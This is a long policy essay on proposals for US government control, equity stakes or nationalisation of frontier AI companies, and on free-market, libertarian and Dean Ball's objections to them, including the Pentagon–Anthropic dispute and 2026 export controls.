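# The libertarian, open-source and accelerationist case against government control of frontier AI

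## What government control of frontier AI could mean and why some want it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of training them. In the United States, private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI do that work. Since 2024, a politically mixed group that includes a former OpenAI researcher, a congressional commission on China and Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the government should own these systems, guard them or decide who may use them. President Trump has also talked about taking a share on a smaller scale. Libertarians, advocates of open-source software and a movement called effective accelerationism oppose most of these ideas. The proposals vary considerably, and "nationalisation" is often the wrong word for them.

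Much of the dispute is about a model's weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's permission and without repeating the expensive training. The leading American companies mostly keep their best weights secret and sell access to the models over the internet. Other developers publish their weights for anyone to download, run and modify. These models are called "open-weights" whether or not the training data and code are also published. Nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied, and someone who steals weights gets the same file a legitimate downloader would.

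### Forms of control, from weak to strong

At the weak end, government control applies only when a company wants to release a model or offer it abroad. The Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's latest models in June 2026 and removed them on 1 July, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. At about the same time, the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). If a developer needs this kind of consent even though no law requires a licence, the arrangement amounts to de facto licensing.

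Emergency powers can apply earlier, while a model is being developed. The Defense Production Act lets the US government put its own orders ahead of other customers' and direct production for national defence. For AI, this would mostly mean assigning chips and data centres to work the government chose, while other customers waited. Early in 2026, during the Pentagon's contract dispute with Anthropic, defence secretary Pete Hegseth raised the possibility of using the Act.

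An equity stake makes the government a shareholder. Under government hosting, training and model weights move to secure sites run by the state, though the company may still own the model. A single state-run project pools the laboratories' staff and computers. Under full ownership, which is nationalisation in the strict sense, the state owns the company or its assets.

Ranking these by strength is a simplification, because a model's ownership, location and control are separate matters. The government does not own U.S. Steel but can veto plant closures and certain other decisions there through a "golden share", SiliconANGLE noted. *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, a discussion at the Council on Foreign Relations, put the federal holding in Intel at about a tenth of the stock, enough to make the government the largest shareholder, yet private managers still run the firm. Soft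 nationalisation is the usual name for state control or a state share without full ownership, whether through equity, procurement pressure, emergency powers or control of releases.

### What the proposals ask for

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, gave the best-known account of a single government AI project in *The Project*, the fourth part of *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028, perhaps as early as late 2026, Washington would be running an effort to build superintelligence, AI much smarter than people. The leading labs would merge "voluntarily" (the ironic quotation marks are his), Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location. He thought this might look like literal nationalisation but did not have to. Cloud companies, labs and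 government could instead form a joint venture that functioned as a project of the national security state, much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin work with the military. The government would control the project and its location, but much of the ownership would remain with the existing owners. Once the dangerous period had passed, the companies could pursue civilian products, as Boeing did when it used technology from its military bombers in the 707.

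The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to report on the security side of trade with China, took up the same historical model that November. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI at least as good as people across all cognitive domains. All 12 commissioners voted for the report. The steps it spelled out are milder than the program's name suggests. Leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies would stay in private hands and receive broad multiyear government contracts, and the goods that AI development needs would get a "DX Rating", the top priority in the defence supply queue.

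Bernie Sanders's plan concerns the ownership of AI companies, not their location. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced on 18 June 2026, would impose a one-time 50 percent tax, payable in stock, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales (Roll Call 2026, citing the bill's text for the threshold). A public fund would hold the shares and a seven-member commission would vote them, according to the press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. With half the votes, the commission could block a company's decisions but would fall just short of the majority needed to impose its own. The president would nominate the commission's members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Large firms with both AI and other businesses would have to separate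 the two.

Sanders's office valued the fund at $7 trillion at June 2026 valuations. A 5 percent annual payout would total $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American, and the money would have to come from the companies' profits or from selling shares. If the companies lost value, a fund holding half the shares would take half the loss. The press release says the companies, not the federal government, would bear such losses, but this is true only in the sense that the public would have paid nothing for its stock.

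The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the government to take full ownership of the AI companies without paying for them. When he made the case on 30 October in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026), many readers on Instagram took it for a call to bail the companies out. Some had in mind the French nationalisations of the 1980s, in which the state paid industry large sums. Three days later a reposted version, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), made clear that the owners should get nothing and named the Defense Production Act as the means. The Act looks insufficient, because the power to put government orders first and direct production falls short of the power to seize a company. The Fifth Amendment also requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use.

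Others on the left agree with Ackerman. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argued in July for going beyond the half that Sanders proposed. The security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders attached a condition, which they state in their title, *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026).

### The case for control

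The fear of theft is the most concrete argument for government control. A spy who copied a model's weights would have, in Aschenbrenner's phrase, "literally a copy of superintelligence". Aschenbrenner doubts that any private company could hold off a full Chinese espionage effort. That would take extreme vetting, constant monitoring of researchers, work inside rooms built for classified material and physical protection of the data centres, some of which only a government can provide. He thinks publishing weights would be even worse, since China and every rogue state would get them free, although he would let open models follow a couple of years behind. He thinks that security alone is close to enough to justify The Project. This seems too quick. The measures he lists are a good case for government hosting, or for close work with the intelligence agencies, but they do not require the labs to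 merge, and still less require the public to own them.

The better argument for merging is the race with China. Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of months could decide a military conflict, and that a country that wants such a lead should put its best scientists and every available chip into one effort. The Commission's recommendation has the same aim. But some who want a national programme think this is the wrong aim. Matt Chessen, a policy fellow at RAND, and Craig Martell, formerly the Pentagon's chief AI officer, prefer the Apollo programme as a model. It was as big as the Manhattan Project (each took about 0.4 percent of GDP a year) but civilian and public. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) warn that a contest over who can build the most favours China, which planned 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035 and was adding power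 generation five times as fast as the United States. They also doubt that AGI is a "wonder weapon". If it is more like electricity, useful nearly everywhere, the country that spreads it best through its economy will win, and trying to keep the knowledge secret will probably fail and slow America down. Opponents of government control make much the same point, though Chessen and Martell favour a large federal programme.

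Advocates of government control argue that competition makes AI development less safe, because each lab has a commercial reason to hurry even if all of them would be safer going slowly. Aschenbrenner wants the option to "spend some of our lead", for example by delaying a training run for three months when tests of a model's behaviour look ambiguous. A single chain of command could order such a delay, whereas rival companies would have to negotiate it. He thinks ordinary regulation would move too slowly once the situation changed from week to week, but he admits that he has no great confidence in a government project either. The original Manhattan Project started badly: Enrico Fermi first got $6,000 for his research, and in 1941 American officials failed for months to act on a British report that a bomb was coming.

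Ackerman's distrust of the companies leads to a similar conclusion. Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Anthropic was meanwhile promoting a draft bill that would let regulators block a model that risked more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Ackerman reads this threshold as permission to kill up to 50 people, which is unfair because a threshold for blocking a release does not make lesser harms lawful. Still, Anthropic was helping to write the threshold for its own products.

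Some also want government control for the sake of democratic legitimacy, which the national-security camp and the left understand differently. Aschenbrenner argues that if superintelligence will be the most powerful weapon in existence, an elected government should command it, because courts, constitutional limits and officers who refuse illegal orders have long kept armies in check. He says the labs' own special governance arrangements "collapsed the first time they were tested", apparently referring to OpenAI, whose board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and had him back within days. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* reports that Altman himself mused in March 2026 that it might be better if building AGI were a government project.

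In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Bernie Sanders argues that AI is a public resource like oil because companies trained their systems on humanity's books, songs, research and code, mostly without permission or payment. Norway and Alaska already run public funds on oil money. Sanders also wants the public to be able to block harmful decisions, which dividends alone would not allow. Both he and Aschenbrenner assume that a government with this much power would continue to answer to its citizens. Aschenbrenner says that the state must take charge "regardless of the Administration", which many of his critics would dispute.

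### The talks on government stakes

The most modest proposal was also the one that came closest to happening in 2026. On 5 June Trump confirmed that he was talking to the heads of the largest AI companies about acquiring "pieces" of their firms so the public could share in the profits. NOTUS reported in *Trump Is Talking With Tech Executives About Acquiring 'Pieces' of Major AI Companies* that the discussions went back more than a year and that Altman had suggested companies give up shares voluntarily. The idea was harder to sell outside OpenAI. Executives at Microsoft and Meta were unreceptive, according to Semafor, and the export controls on Anthropic's models threatened to make any meeting tense.

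Reports on 2 July said that OpenAI had offered the government a 5 percent stake in itself and hoped other labs would do the same. Tom's Hardware pointed out that the offer came days after the government delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model, and that Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign of joining. The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake* cites a person familiar with the matter who denied that the two had discussed one. Axios reported that the talks were "very preliminary" and that a deal would probably need an act of Congress, since the Intel stake had rested on an existing law, the CHIPS Act. Axios also noted that a government that owned shares in OpenAI would have a financial interest in its own decisions about whether to hold back OpenAI's models. The latest detailed reports, from early July, describe no agreement, and it is unclear whether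 the talks progressed afterwards.

Even 5 percent is too much for some on the right. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, criticised Sanders's bill but admitted that it appeals to conservatives too. He blamed AI executives for advertising the dangers of their products without explaining the benefits.

The organised opposition falls into several camps. Libertarians distrust the state in general; Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), treats calls for central management as something every major technological revolution eventually brings. The policy writer Dean Ball accepts some oversight but fears what officials would do with much more power. Advocates of open weights distrust any small group of controllers, so a closed government site worries them as much as a closed corporate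 one. Effective accelerationists, whose movement began online in 2022, share that dislike of central control and also object to slowing AI development.

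## The free-market case from Andreessen Horowitz and libertarian think tanks

The free-market objection starts from the premise that nobody can tell in advance which AI designs will work or what people will use them for. The only way to find out is to try, and many rival firms can try more things than one government can. The best-known proponents of this argument are Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and invest in AI startups. Researchers at two free-market think tanks in Washington, the R Street Institute and the Cato Institute, have produced more careful versions.

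### Why a state owner would choose badly

The theory comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that the facts an economy needs are scattered among millions of buyers and sellers. No central office can gather them in time, he argued, but prices convey them without anyone being in charge. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) calls the market a "discovery machine" on these grounds. A company that guesses wrong loses its customers and must learn or close, while a state laboratory can ask Congress for more money.

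The history of AI gives this some support. In 2016 the most celebrated AI system was AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go. A government picking a national champion that year could easily have backed game-playing systems. A year later, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI, then a small nonprofit, committed heavily to building larger versions. In *Government Ownership Isn’t the Answer to AI Anxiety*, written for Cato, Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) make a similar point about the internet. In 1998 a magazine explained how Yahoo had won the search wars, and in 2007 a newspaper asked whether MySpace would ever lose its monopoly. They think AI in 2026 is about where the internet was in 1996.

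Huddleston and DeHaven doubt that the government would easily reverse an early choice, which would make that choice matter more. A regulator might hesitate to enforce a rule that lowered the value of the government's shares, and a procurement office might buy from the company the government partly owned. Private investors who saw this might put less money into the company's rivals, so a poor choice could survive for years.

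Adam Thierer's June 2026 essay for the R Street Institute gives the best historical example of such protection. The economist Alfred Kahn wrote in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry's performance comes to confuse the public interest with the interests of existing companies. President Carter later put him in charge of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set airline routes and fares and had not admitted a new major carrier in about forty years. Kahn decided the only cure was to abolish the Board, and Congress did. The Board regulated airlines but did not own them, so the example counts more against licensing AI models than against government ownership of AI companies.

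The discovery argument does not adequately address the harms that make the strongest case for government control. Markets are good at revealing what buyers want, but much worse at accounting for harm to people outside the sale, such as the victims of a cyberattack carried out with a stolen model. Trial and error also assumes that the errors are survivable, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's case for a single government project rests on the fear that some would not be. Huddleston and DeHaven would apply existing law to particular harms such as fraud and civil rights abuses, and Thierer would accept generally applicable regulation and broad-based taxes. These measures seem adequate for fraud, which courts can punish afterwards, but they offer little protection against a catastrophe. It is also uncertain whether a government owner would prevent one, since a single laboratory could still make one large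 mistake.

### Baptists and bootleggers

*Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) also uses the economist Bruce Yandle's idea of "Baptists and bootleggers" to explain why bad controls win support. Baptists supported Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s, because they sincerely thought drink was harmful. Bootleggers profited from the ban because it shut down their legal competitors. In AI, the Baptists are the people who honestly fear the technology, and the bootleggers are executives who would gain from rules that newcomers could not afford to follow. Andreessen wrote, "The problem with the Bootleggers is that they win" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2023).

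Economists call the result regulatory capture, in which established firms bend the rules that lawmakers meant to restrain them. This can happen without bribery. A safety review costs roughly the same for a company with ten employees as for one with ten thousand, so the large company can easily afford it and the small one may give up. Lawmakers also need technical advice, and most of the experts work for the large companies. Fortune (2023) reported that Andreessen said on a podcast that big firms "basically want a government-protected cartel" in which nobody could enter the AI business without "fleets of lawyers".

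This is a good reason to look hard at who is asking for a rule, but the Baptists' warnings can be true even if somebody profits from them. Lawmakers can also exempt small companies. OpenAI's Sam Altman has said that safety rules should affect only OpenAI and a handful of others at the frontier. An exemption would protect most startups, though a startup that reached the frontier would lose it.

A year later, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) made regulatory capture the basis of a political programme in *The Little Tech Agenda*. They called bad government policy the greatest threat to startups, which they named "Little Tech". They promised to support politicians who backed startups and oppose those who did not, regardless of their party or other views. Their complaints went well beyond AI and included agencies that hounded cryptocurrency firms, regulators who stopped big companies from buying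 startups, defence contracts that favoured old suppliers, and a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains, which they said would kill venture capital.

Much of what they wanted from the government was help, including more skilled immigration, military purchases from new companies and a "whole-of-government program" to make American technology firms succeed abroad. They also partly credited America's technological lead to long-term public investment in research. They therefore object to a government that protects incumbents or directs development, but not to one that funds research or buys from startups.

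### The disputed White House meetings

Andreessen says he heard the cartel plan from the government. He and Horowitz met Biden administration officials in spring 2024, and Andreessen later told the podcaster Joe Rogan that the officials had described "full government control". In the transcript at Inside Analysis, he says they told him not to bother with AI startups, because there would be two or three large companies and the government would control them. He has also said he told the officials that nobody could restrict mathematics that was already public. By his account, they replied that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same to the mathematics used in AI.

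The meetings played a key part in Andreessen's endorsement of Trump, according to TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024). He donated at least $4.5 million to pro-Trump groups, according to The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*.

Altman gave a different account when the same interviewer, Bari Weiss, asked him about it. "I don't think it's true, I don't know what he's referencing," he said, as quoted in Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*. He said he had met with officials and other AI companies and had never heard such a plan, and he doubted that the administration was competent enough to carry it out. He is not an ideal witness, because OpenAI would presumably have been one of the two or three companies and he was describing his own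 meetings, not Andreessen's.

Horowitz's earlier account is more useful. On a podcast in July 2024, a couple of months after the meetings, he complained that the White House thought startups would not matter and that "only a few companies will be able to field big models". *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, a hostile Techdirt article by Mike Masnick, quotes the remark. Horowitz was describing a forecast about who could afford to train large models. Andreessen later described it to Rogan as a decision to forbid everyone else. Perhaps the officials predicted a concentrated industry, even with some approval, and Andreessen mistook the prediction for a plan. The remark about classified physics is harder to explain that way, and nobody outside the meetings can settle the question without notes from them.

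Biden's executive order of October 2023 was far milder than the plan Andreessen described. It used the Defense Production Act to make developers notify the Commerce Department when they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, a level that no publicly known model had then reached. Developers also had to explain how they protected the model's weights and hand over the results of their safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them to the government. The order did not require licences or limit the number of AI companies. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

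The story resurfaced in March 2026, when David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, replied "True" to a clip of Andreessen telling it. He added that Biden's AI staff had gone on to work for Anthropic. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative site, reported that his post drew nearly 60 million views. Sacks had not worked in the Biden administration, so his endorsement is weak evidence of what its officials said.

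### Whether a stake is as bad as ownership

Thierer argues that equity stakes have the same flaw as full nationalisation, because officials replace competition with political decisions. His main evidence that a small formal interest can carry real power is the government's golden share in U.S. Steel, which the Trump administration used to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois.

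With an AI company, officials could apply the same pressure to what a model tells its users. Thierer points to Brendan Carr, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war and over jokes about Trump. Carr's threats make political pressure on AI companies easy to believe in, but the government owned no shares in the broadcasters, so refusing a government stake in an AI company would not remove the danger.

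Huddleston and DeHaven also doubt that any deal could be voluntary when the same government decides on a company's contracts, antitrust cases and data centre permits. A stake might also give officials a new way to get users' data. They object to Bernie Sanders's bill on separate legal grounds, borrowing the law professor Ilya Somin's argument that seizing half of a company's stock remains a taking of private property even if Congress calls it a tax.

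After news of a possible 5 percent government stake in OpenAI, Thierer noted in the R Street Institute's *Statement on the Trump administration’s proposed stake in OpenAI* that the leading AI labs were not yet profitable. He warned that if the market fell, a company partly owned by the government might expect taxpayers to rescue it.

Thierer is right about golden shares and about the 50 percent voting stake that Sanders proposes. His argument is weaker against a small holding without votes or board seats, which would give officials a financial interest but no direct say. Norway's oil fund, which supporters of public stakes often cite, owns shares in thousands of companies without running them, but it invests only abroad, so the Norwegian government seldom regulates the companies it partly owns. If an American fund held shares in OpenAI, the US government would have a conflict of interest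 because it would also regulate the company.

### What the history supports

Critics of state control often cite the history of nuclear power. In 1946 Congress gave a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, a monopoly over nuclear technology. The Commission owned all the fissile material, and private companies could not own a reactor until Congress changed the law in 1954. In a 2023 article in The Hill, James Erwin of Americans for Tax Reform, an anti-tax group, calls this a "cautionary tale" because the government prioritized bombs over electricity. He was responding to a proposal to copy the Commission's model for AI, in which the government would own the infrastructure and private companies would operate it.

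State ownership cannot have been the main obstacle to civilian nuclear power. The Soviet Union connected a small state-owned plant to its grid in 1954, and Britain opened a much larger one, also state-owned, in 1956. The first full-scale American plant devoted to civilian power started up at the end of 1957. France later got most of its electricity from reactors built by a state-owned company. Erwin's example better supports a narrower worry, that an owner with a military mission will put that mission first and delay civilian uses. This would apply to a secret AI project run by the national security agencies.

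In a 2024 reply to Aschenbrenner, the economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok argued from history that governments mostly bought electricity, steel and computing from private industry, even though all three were essential to military power. An enemy who understands electricity still cannot build a stealth bomber without the blueprints, so the state can guard the last few steps of production and leave the rest open. He thought nuclear weapons were the exception because a bomb is only a weapon. Tabarrok expected AI to resemble electricity, a general input that becomes militarily useful only after someone combines it with secret data and specialised tools.

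He made this conditional on how much extra work a model needs before it is dangerous, and that condition now looks less secure. Anthropic's Mythos, a general-purpose model, can find security flaws that attackers could exploit. Unlike electricity, Mythos has this dangerous ability built in, and fear of it helped bring about the government's restrictions in June 2026. But defenders want to use Mythos to find and patch the flaws first, and a state monopoly could keep the model from many of them.

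The Manhattan Project is the hardest case for the free-market side to explain. The US Army took charge in 1942 and tested a bomb in July 1945. The project's leaders paid for several methods of enriching uranium at once, produced plutonium as well, and developed two kinds of bomb, whereas Hayek's followers would expect a government to choose one approach early. A rich government in a hurry can apparently run its own competition. But the goal was a single device with one customer, and everybody could tell whether it had worked. The project is a poor model for finding out what hospitals, schools and software companies will do with AI.

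The internet began with public money too. Where's Your Ed At's *Everything Looks Like a Nail*, a reply to Andreessen's manifesto, credits the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the European physics laboratory CERN. Mosaic, the browser that launched Andreessen's career, came out of a publicly funded centre at the University of Illinois. These examples show that governments can produce important technology. But the internet's commercial boom came after Washington stopped running the main network and let private companies take over. Similarly, the military paid for early computers and bought most of the first microchips without owning the industry. In these cases the state did well as a funder and early customer, but there is much less evidence that it does well as the long-term owner of a general-purpose technology.

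### The firm's money and its bet on Trump

Andreessen Horowitz has invested in AI developers including Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI, and it would lose money if a state project replaced them. Karpf (2024), in *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense*, counted nearly $50 million in political spending by the firm, most of it through a cryptocurrency group that spent $10 million against one Democratic congresswoman. Masnick adds that Andreessen sat for years on the board of Meta, although his firm claims to speak for "little tech". In Andreessen's own terms, the think tanks are the "Baptists" of deregulation, who believe in it, and his firm is the "bootlegger", which profits from it. That financial interest justifies suspicion of the firm, but it doesn't refute the free-market argument, which draws on Hayek and doesn't depend on the firm's motives.

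The charge about Trump is more damaging. In July 2024 Andreessen and Horowitz said Trump had confirmed over a three-hour dinner that he would repeal Biden's "dangerous" order. He kept that promise, and in June 2026 he signed an order of his own that expressly rejected mandatory licensing of new models, as the libertarian magazine Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) pointed out. But that same month his administration forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models and held up OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Officials then let about 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos, with "no process or transparency", in the words of the technology analyst Evans (2026). Even after the export controls ended, Fortune (2026) described what remained as "essentially a licensing regime".

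Masnick concludes that the two investors never cared about policy and only wanted a president who returned their calls. He cannot know their motives, and they may just have made a mistake in backing a candidate who later did the opposite. The events also support the free-market argument more than they support the firm's politics. Vague powers became political discretion, as Thierer feared. But Andreessen's theory of capture predicts that incumbents gain from control, and here control held back two of the largest AI companies.

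Some of Trump's allies said so publicly. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), Sacks warned that "we deviate from that strategy at our peril", referring to Trump's earlier promise to win the AI race by favouring innovation. No statement by Andreessen Horowitz for or against the June restrictions has come to light, and Masnick found no sign that its founders regretted their choice.

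Andreessen had chances to say more. On 25 June, with the restrictions in force, he gave a long interview at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The firm's summary in *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026) covers regulation as a barrier to progress and export controls in general, but does not mention the blocked models. Coinlive reported that he also posted a satire on X that exaggerated the arguments both for and against AI regulation. In November 2025, the firm was still promoting a conversation with Sacks about the "regulatory capture playbook" of certain AI companies (a16z, *David Sacks*, 2025). Andreessen now sits on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to CSIS's *Beyond P(doom)* (2026). That role gives him more reason to raise objections with the administration in private, and he may have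 done so.

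## Dean Ball's case about state power and military use

Dean Ball expects AI to become extremely powerful, but he does not want the state to monopolise it. He was the main drafter of America's AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's July 2025 strategy, while working at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Soon after leaving, he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the chance of superintelligence within 20 years was at least 80 percent. He therefore cannot dismiss the worries behind calls for state control, but he objects to what officials would do with the technology, particularly in war and surveillance.

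In June 2026 Ball announced that he was joining OpenAI to build a policy team, and he explained the decision in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. The job gives him a financial interest in keeping frontier AI private. But he had made much of his case by March, when he was defending Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals.

Ball does not seem to have written at length in 2024 or 2025 about a single state-run AI project of the kind Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted, but what he did write is consistent with his later view. In 2024 he argued for a limited federal role in AI infrastructure. In another essay that year, which the Alexander Hamilton Institute quoted, he argued that no single "we" decides where technology goes. The Action Plan is less consistent with his later view, since Ball says it refers indirectly to the military commandeering the country's data centres in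 a national crisis.

In September 2025, Ball worried that the armed forces would adopt AI too slowly because they worked too little with AI companies. Six months later, the Pentagon was trying to punish one of those companies, and Ball said he had trouble trusting the executive branch to govern AI at all.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In summer 2024 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, agreed to use Anthropic's model Claude on classified systems. The contract ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that find, track and kill a target with no person involved. Trump's officials expanded the deal to as much as $200 million in July 2025 and kept both limits. That autumn Emil Michael, an under secretary, reviewed the contract and demanded that it allow "all lawful use" instead. Ball said on the EconTalk podcast that Anthropic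 gave up many of its other restrictions but would not drop these two (Hoover Institution transcript, 2026).

The surveillance limit shows why the word "lawful" mattered. Many weather apps sell their users' location data, and the government can buy it without a warrant. National security law often does not count this as surveillance. Until recently people had some protection because a human analyst had to spend hours piecing together one person's life. AI could remove that protection by doing the work of tens of millions of analysts.

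Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was narrower. In a statement quoted by the technology analyst Ben Thompson in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that current models were too unreliable for such weapons and offered to help the Pentagon with research to improve their reliability. According to Amodei, the Pentagon threatened to drop Anthropic, designate it a supply chain risk, and use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove its limits. He pointed out that the last two threats contradict each other, because one treats Claude as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential.

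At the end of February 2026, defence secretary Pete Hegseth announced the designation, a label the government had previously reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries. He added that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have cut the company off from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose data centres it rents. The same day, OpenAI said it had reached an agreement for classified work. OpenAI relied on safeguards built into its system, and Ball did not think the contract gave the protections Anthropic had wanted. The formal order against Anthropic came about a week later and was much narrower. It barred contractors only from using Claude on Pentagon work.

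Anthropic sued, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard the case in May. It had not ruled when Ball discussed the case in June. He thought the dispute could reach the Supreme Court by summer 2027. Meanwhile, the Pentagon was phasing out Claude, but other agencies kept using it. The National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, kept its contract and reportedly honoured both of Anthropic's limits. If so, the limits were workable even for an agency whose main work is surveillance.

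### The argument of "Clawed"

Ball set out his case in March 2026 in *Clawed*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He first accepts part of the Pentagon's complaint. Military contracts contain many restrictions. A supplier may bar the use of its equipment in certain countries, or certify a fighter jet only for certain conditions. But most of these restrictions describe what a product can safely do. Anthropic's terms felt to him more like policy, as if the jet's maker had forbidden the air force to fly above some altitude. He thinks the military should probably refuse such terms and that companies should not try to set them. On EconTalk he went further, saying that if the limits mattered so much, Anthropic should not have sold to the Pentagon until Congress wrote them into law.

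This concession is perhaps larger than necessary. The weapons limit, at least, rested on a judgement about reliability, which is close to Ball's own example of the jet. Both administrations had also signed the terms.

Ball argues that if the Pentagon disliked the terms, it could have cancelled the contract and said why. The Pentagon also worried that another supplier might build a product on Claude, which would indirectly subject the military to Anthropic's limits. Ball says a new procurement rule could have prevented this by making subcontractors waive such terms. The dispute could then have ended with Anthropic losing its classified work.

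The government instead tried to harm the company's other business, and Ball sees this as an attack on private property. He imagines the military asking Google for everyone's search records and threatening the same designation if it refused. Google would be paid but could not set terms or refuse the deal. Ball sees no difference in principle between this and what happened to Anthropic. The cases differ somewhat, because the final order left Anthropic free to sell to everyone outside Pentagon work. But Hegseth's announcement went much further than the order, and investors had to take it seriously. Ball expected them to charge more to finance AI companies, and foreign customers to look for alternatives.

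Ball ends by asking readers not to assume that "democratic" control means control by the government. In his account, Congress now passes few laws, so each president stretches executive power further than the last. He blames both parties and says the trend is older than Trump. Handing AI to "the people's government" would therefore in practice mean handing it to whoever runs the executive branch. He fears companies less than the government because they lack what he calls the "monopoly on legitimate violence".

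This argument also applies to state ownership, where the risk is militarisation. A government that owned the best model would write its own terms of use, and no supplier could refuse it. Military and intelligence agencies are the most able to guard a secret site, and they also have the most use for surveillance and targeting. Ball says that Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, cut missile-targeting teams from 2,000 people to 20. Aschenbrenner counts on officers to refuse illegal orders, but a team of 20 has far fewer people who might refuse.

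Private ownership does not prevent militarisation either. A private company can refuse to work with the military, but Google and OpenAI both agreed to. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #5* reports Andreas Kirsch's account that Google signed a Pentagon contract although 600 employees had urged it not to give in.

### Licensing without a licence

In early June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on cybersecurity and AI that set up a voluntary programme for the government to test frontier models 30 days before release. The intelligence agencies, in practice mainly the NSA, would run the tests, and most of the details would be classified. Ball welcomed the parts of the order about fixing flaws in important software, but he predicted that the testing would not stay voluntary.

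The export controls on Anthropic came on Friday 12 June, with about 90 minutes' notice. They barred access by anyone who was not a US person, but Fable 5, the public model, and Mythos 5, a more restricted one, went offline for Americans too. Officials blamed a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Mowshowitz wrote in thezvi's *AI #173* that the jailbreak amounted to asking Fable to fix some code, and that older models easily found the same weaknesses. Later the administration objected that Anthropic had given Mythos to a company with Chinese links. The company was SK Telecom, a South Korean phone operator whose parent group also owns a leading maker of memory chips for AI. Anthropic had announced weeks earlier that it was expanding access to companies in allied countries.

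Mythos returned to the 100 or so approved American institutions two weeks later. OpenAI's delayed model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went to about 20 organisations that the White House had approved. According to the law firm Steptoe, the list was secret and nobody could apply to join it. Fable returned worldwide when the controls ended. Frontier models are on public sale again, but Anthropic had to agree to look for security flaws in its own models, report malicious use and coordinate future launches with the government.

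Ball called this a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). His main complaint was that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. An ordinary licence comes with a list of requirements and usually a way to appeal. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* puts much of the blame on legislators, who failed to write any rules despite years of warnings. Ball would probably accept that, since he wants Congress involved. But by the same reasoning, opposing every AI law, as some of his allies do, can leave officials with more discretion.

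Ball thinks secrecy makes the decisions worse as well as less accountable. In his account, a society processes information through millions of people working in parallel on how to live with each new ability of AI, and a public debate can draw on that work in a way a closed group cannot. This is Hayek's point about scattered knowledge, applied to safety policy instead of prices. Ball described the closed group in this episode as about 20 people, 15 of whom knew little about AI. The Commerce Department's own testing centre, CAISI, was under a stop-work order for most of the episode.

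The SK Telecom complaint is good evidence for Ball's argument, because people who knew the Korean chip industry could have told officials why the company deserved protection. But some relevant knowledge should stay secret. The NSA may know which power stations have unpatched software, for example, and publishing the list would help attackers. Ball himself calls the agency's experts excellent. His argument is stronger against secret standards and a secret list of customers than against secret tests.

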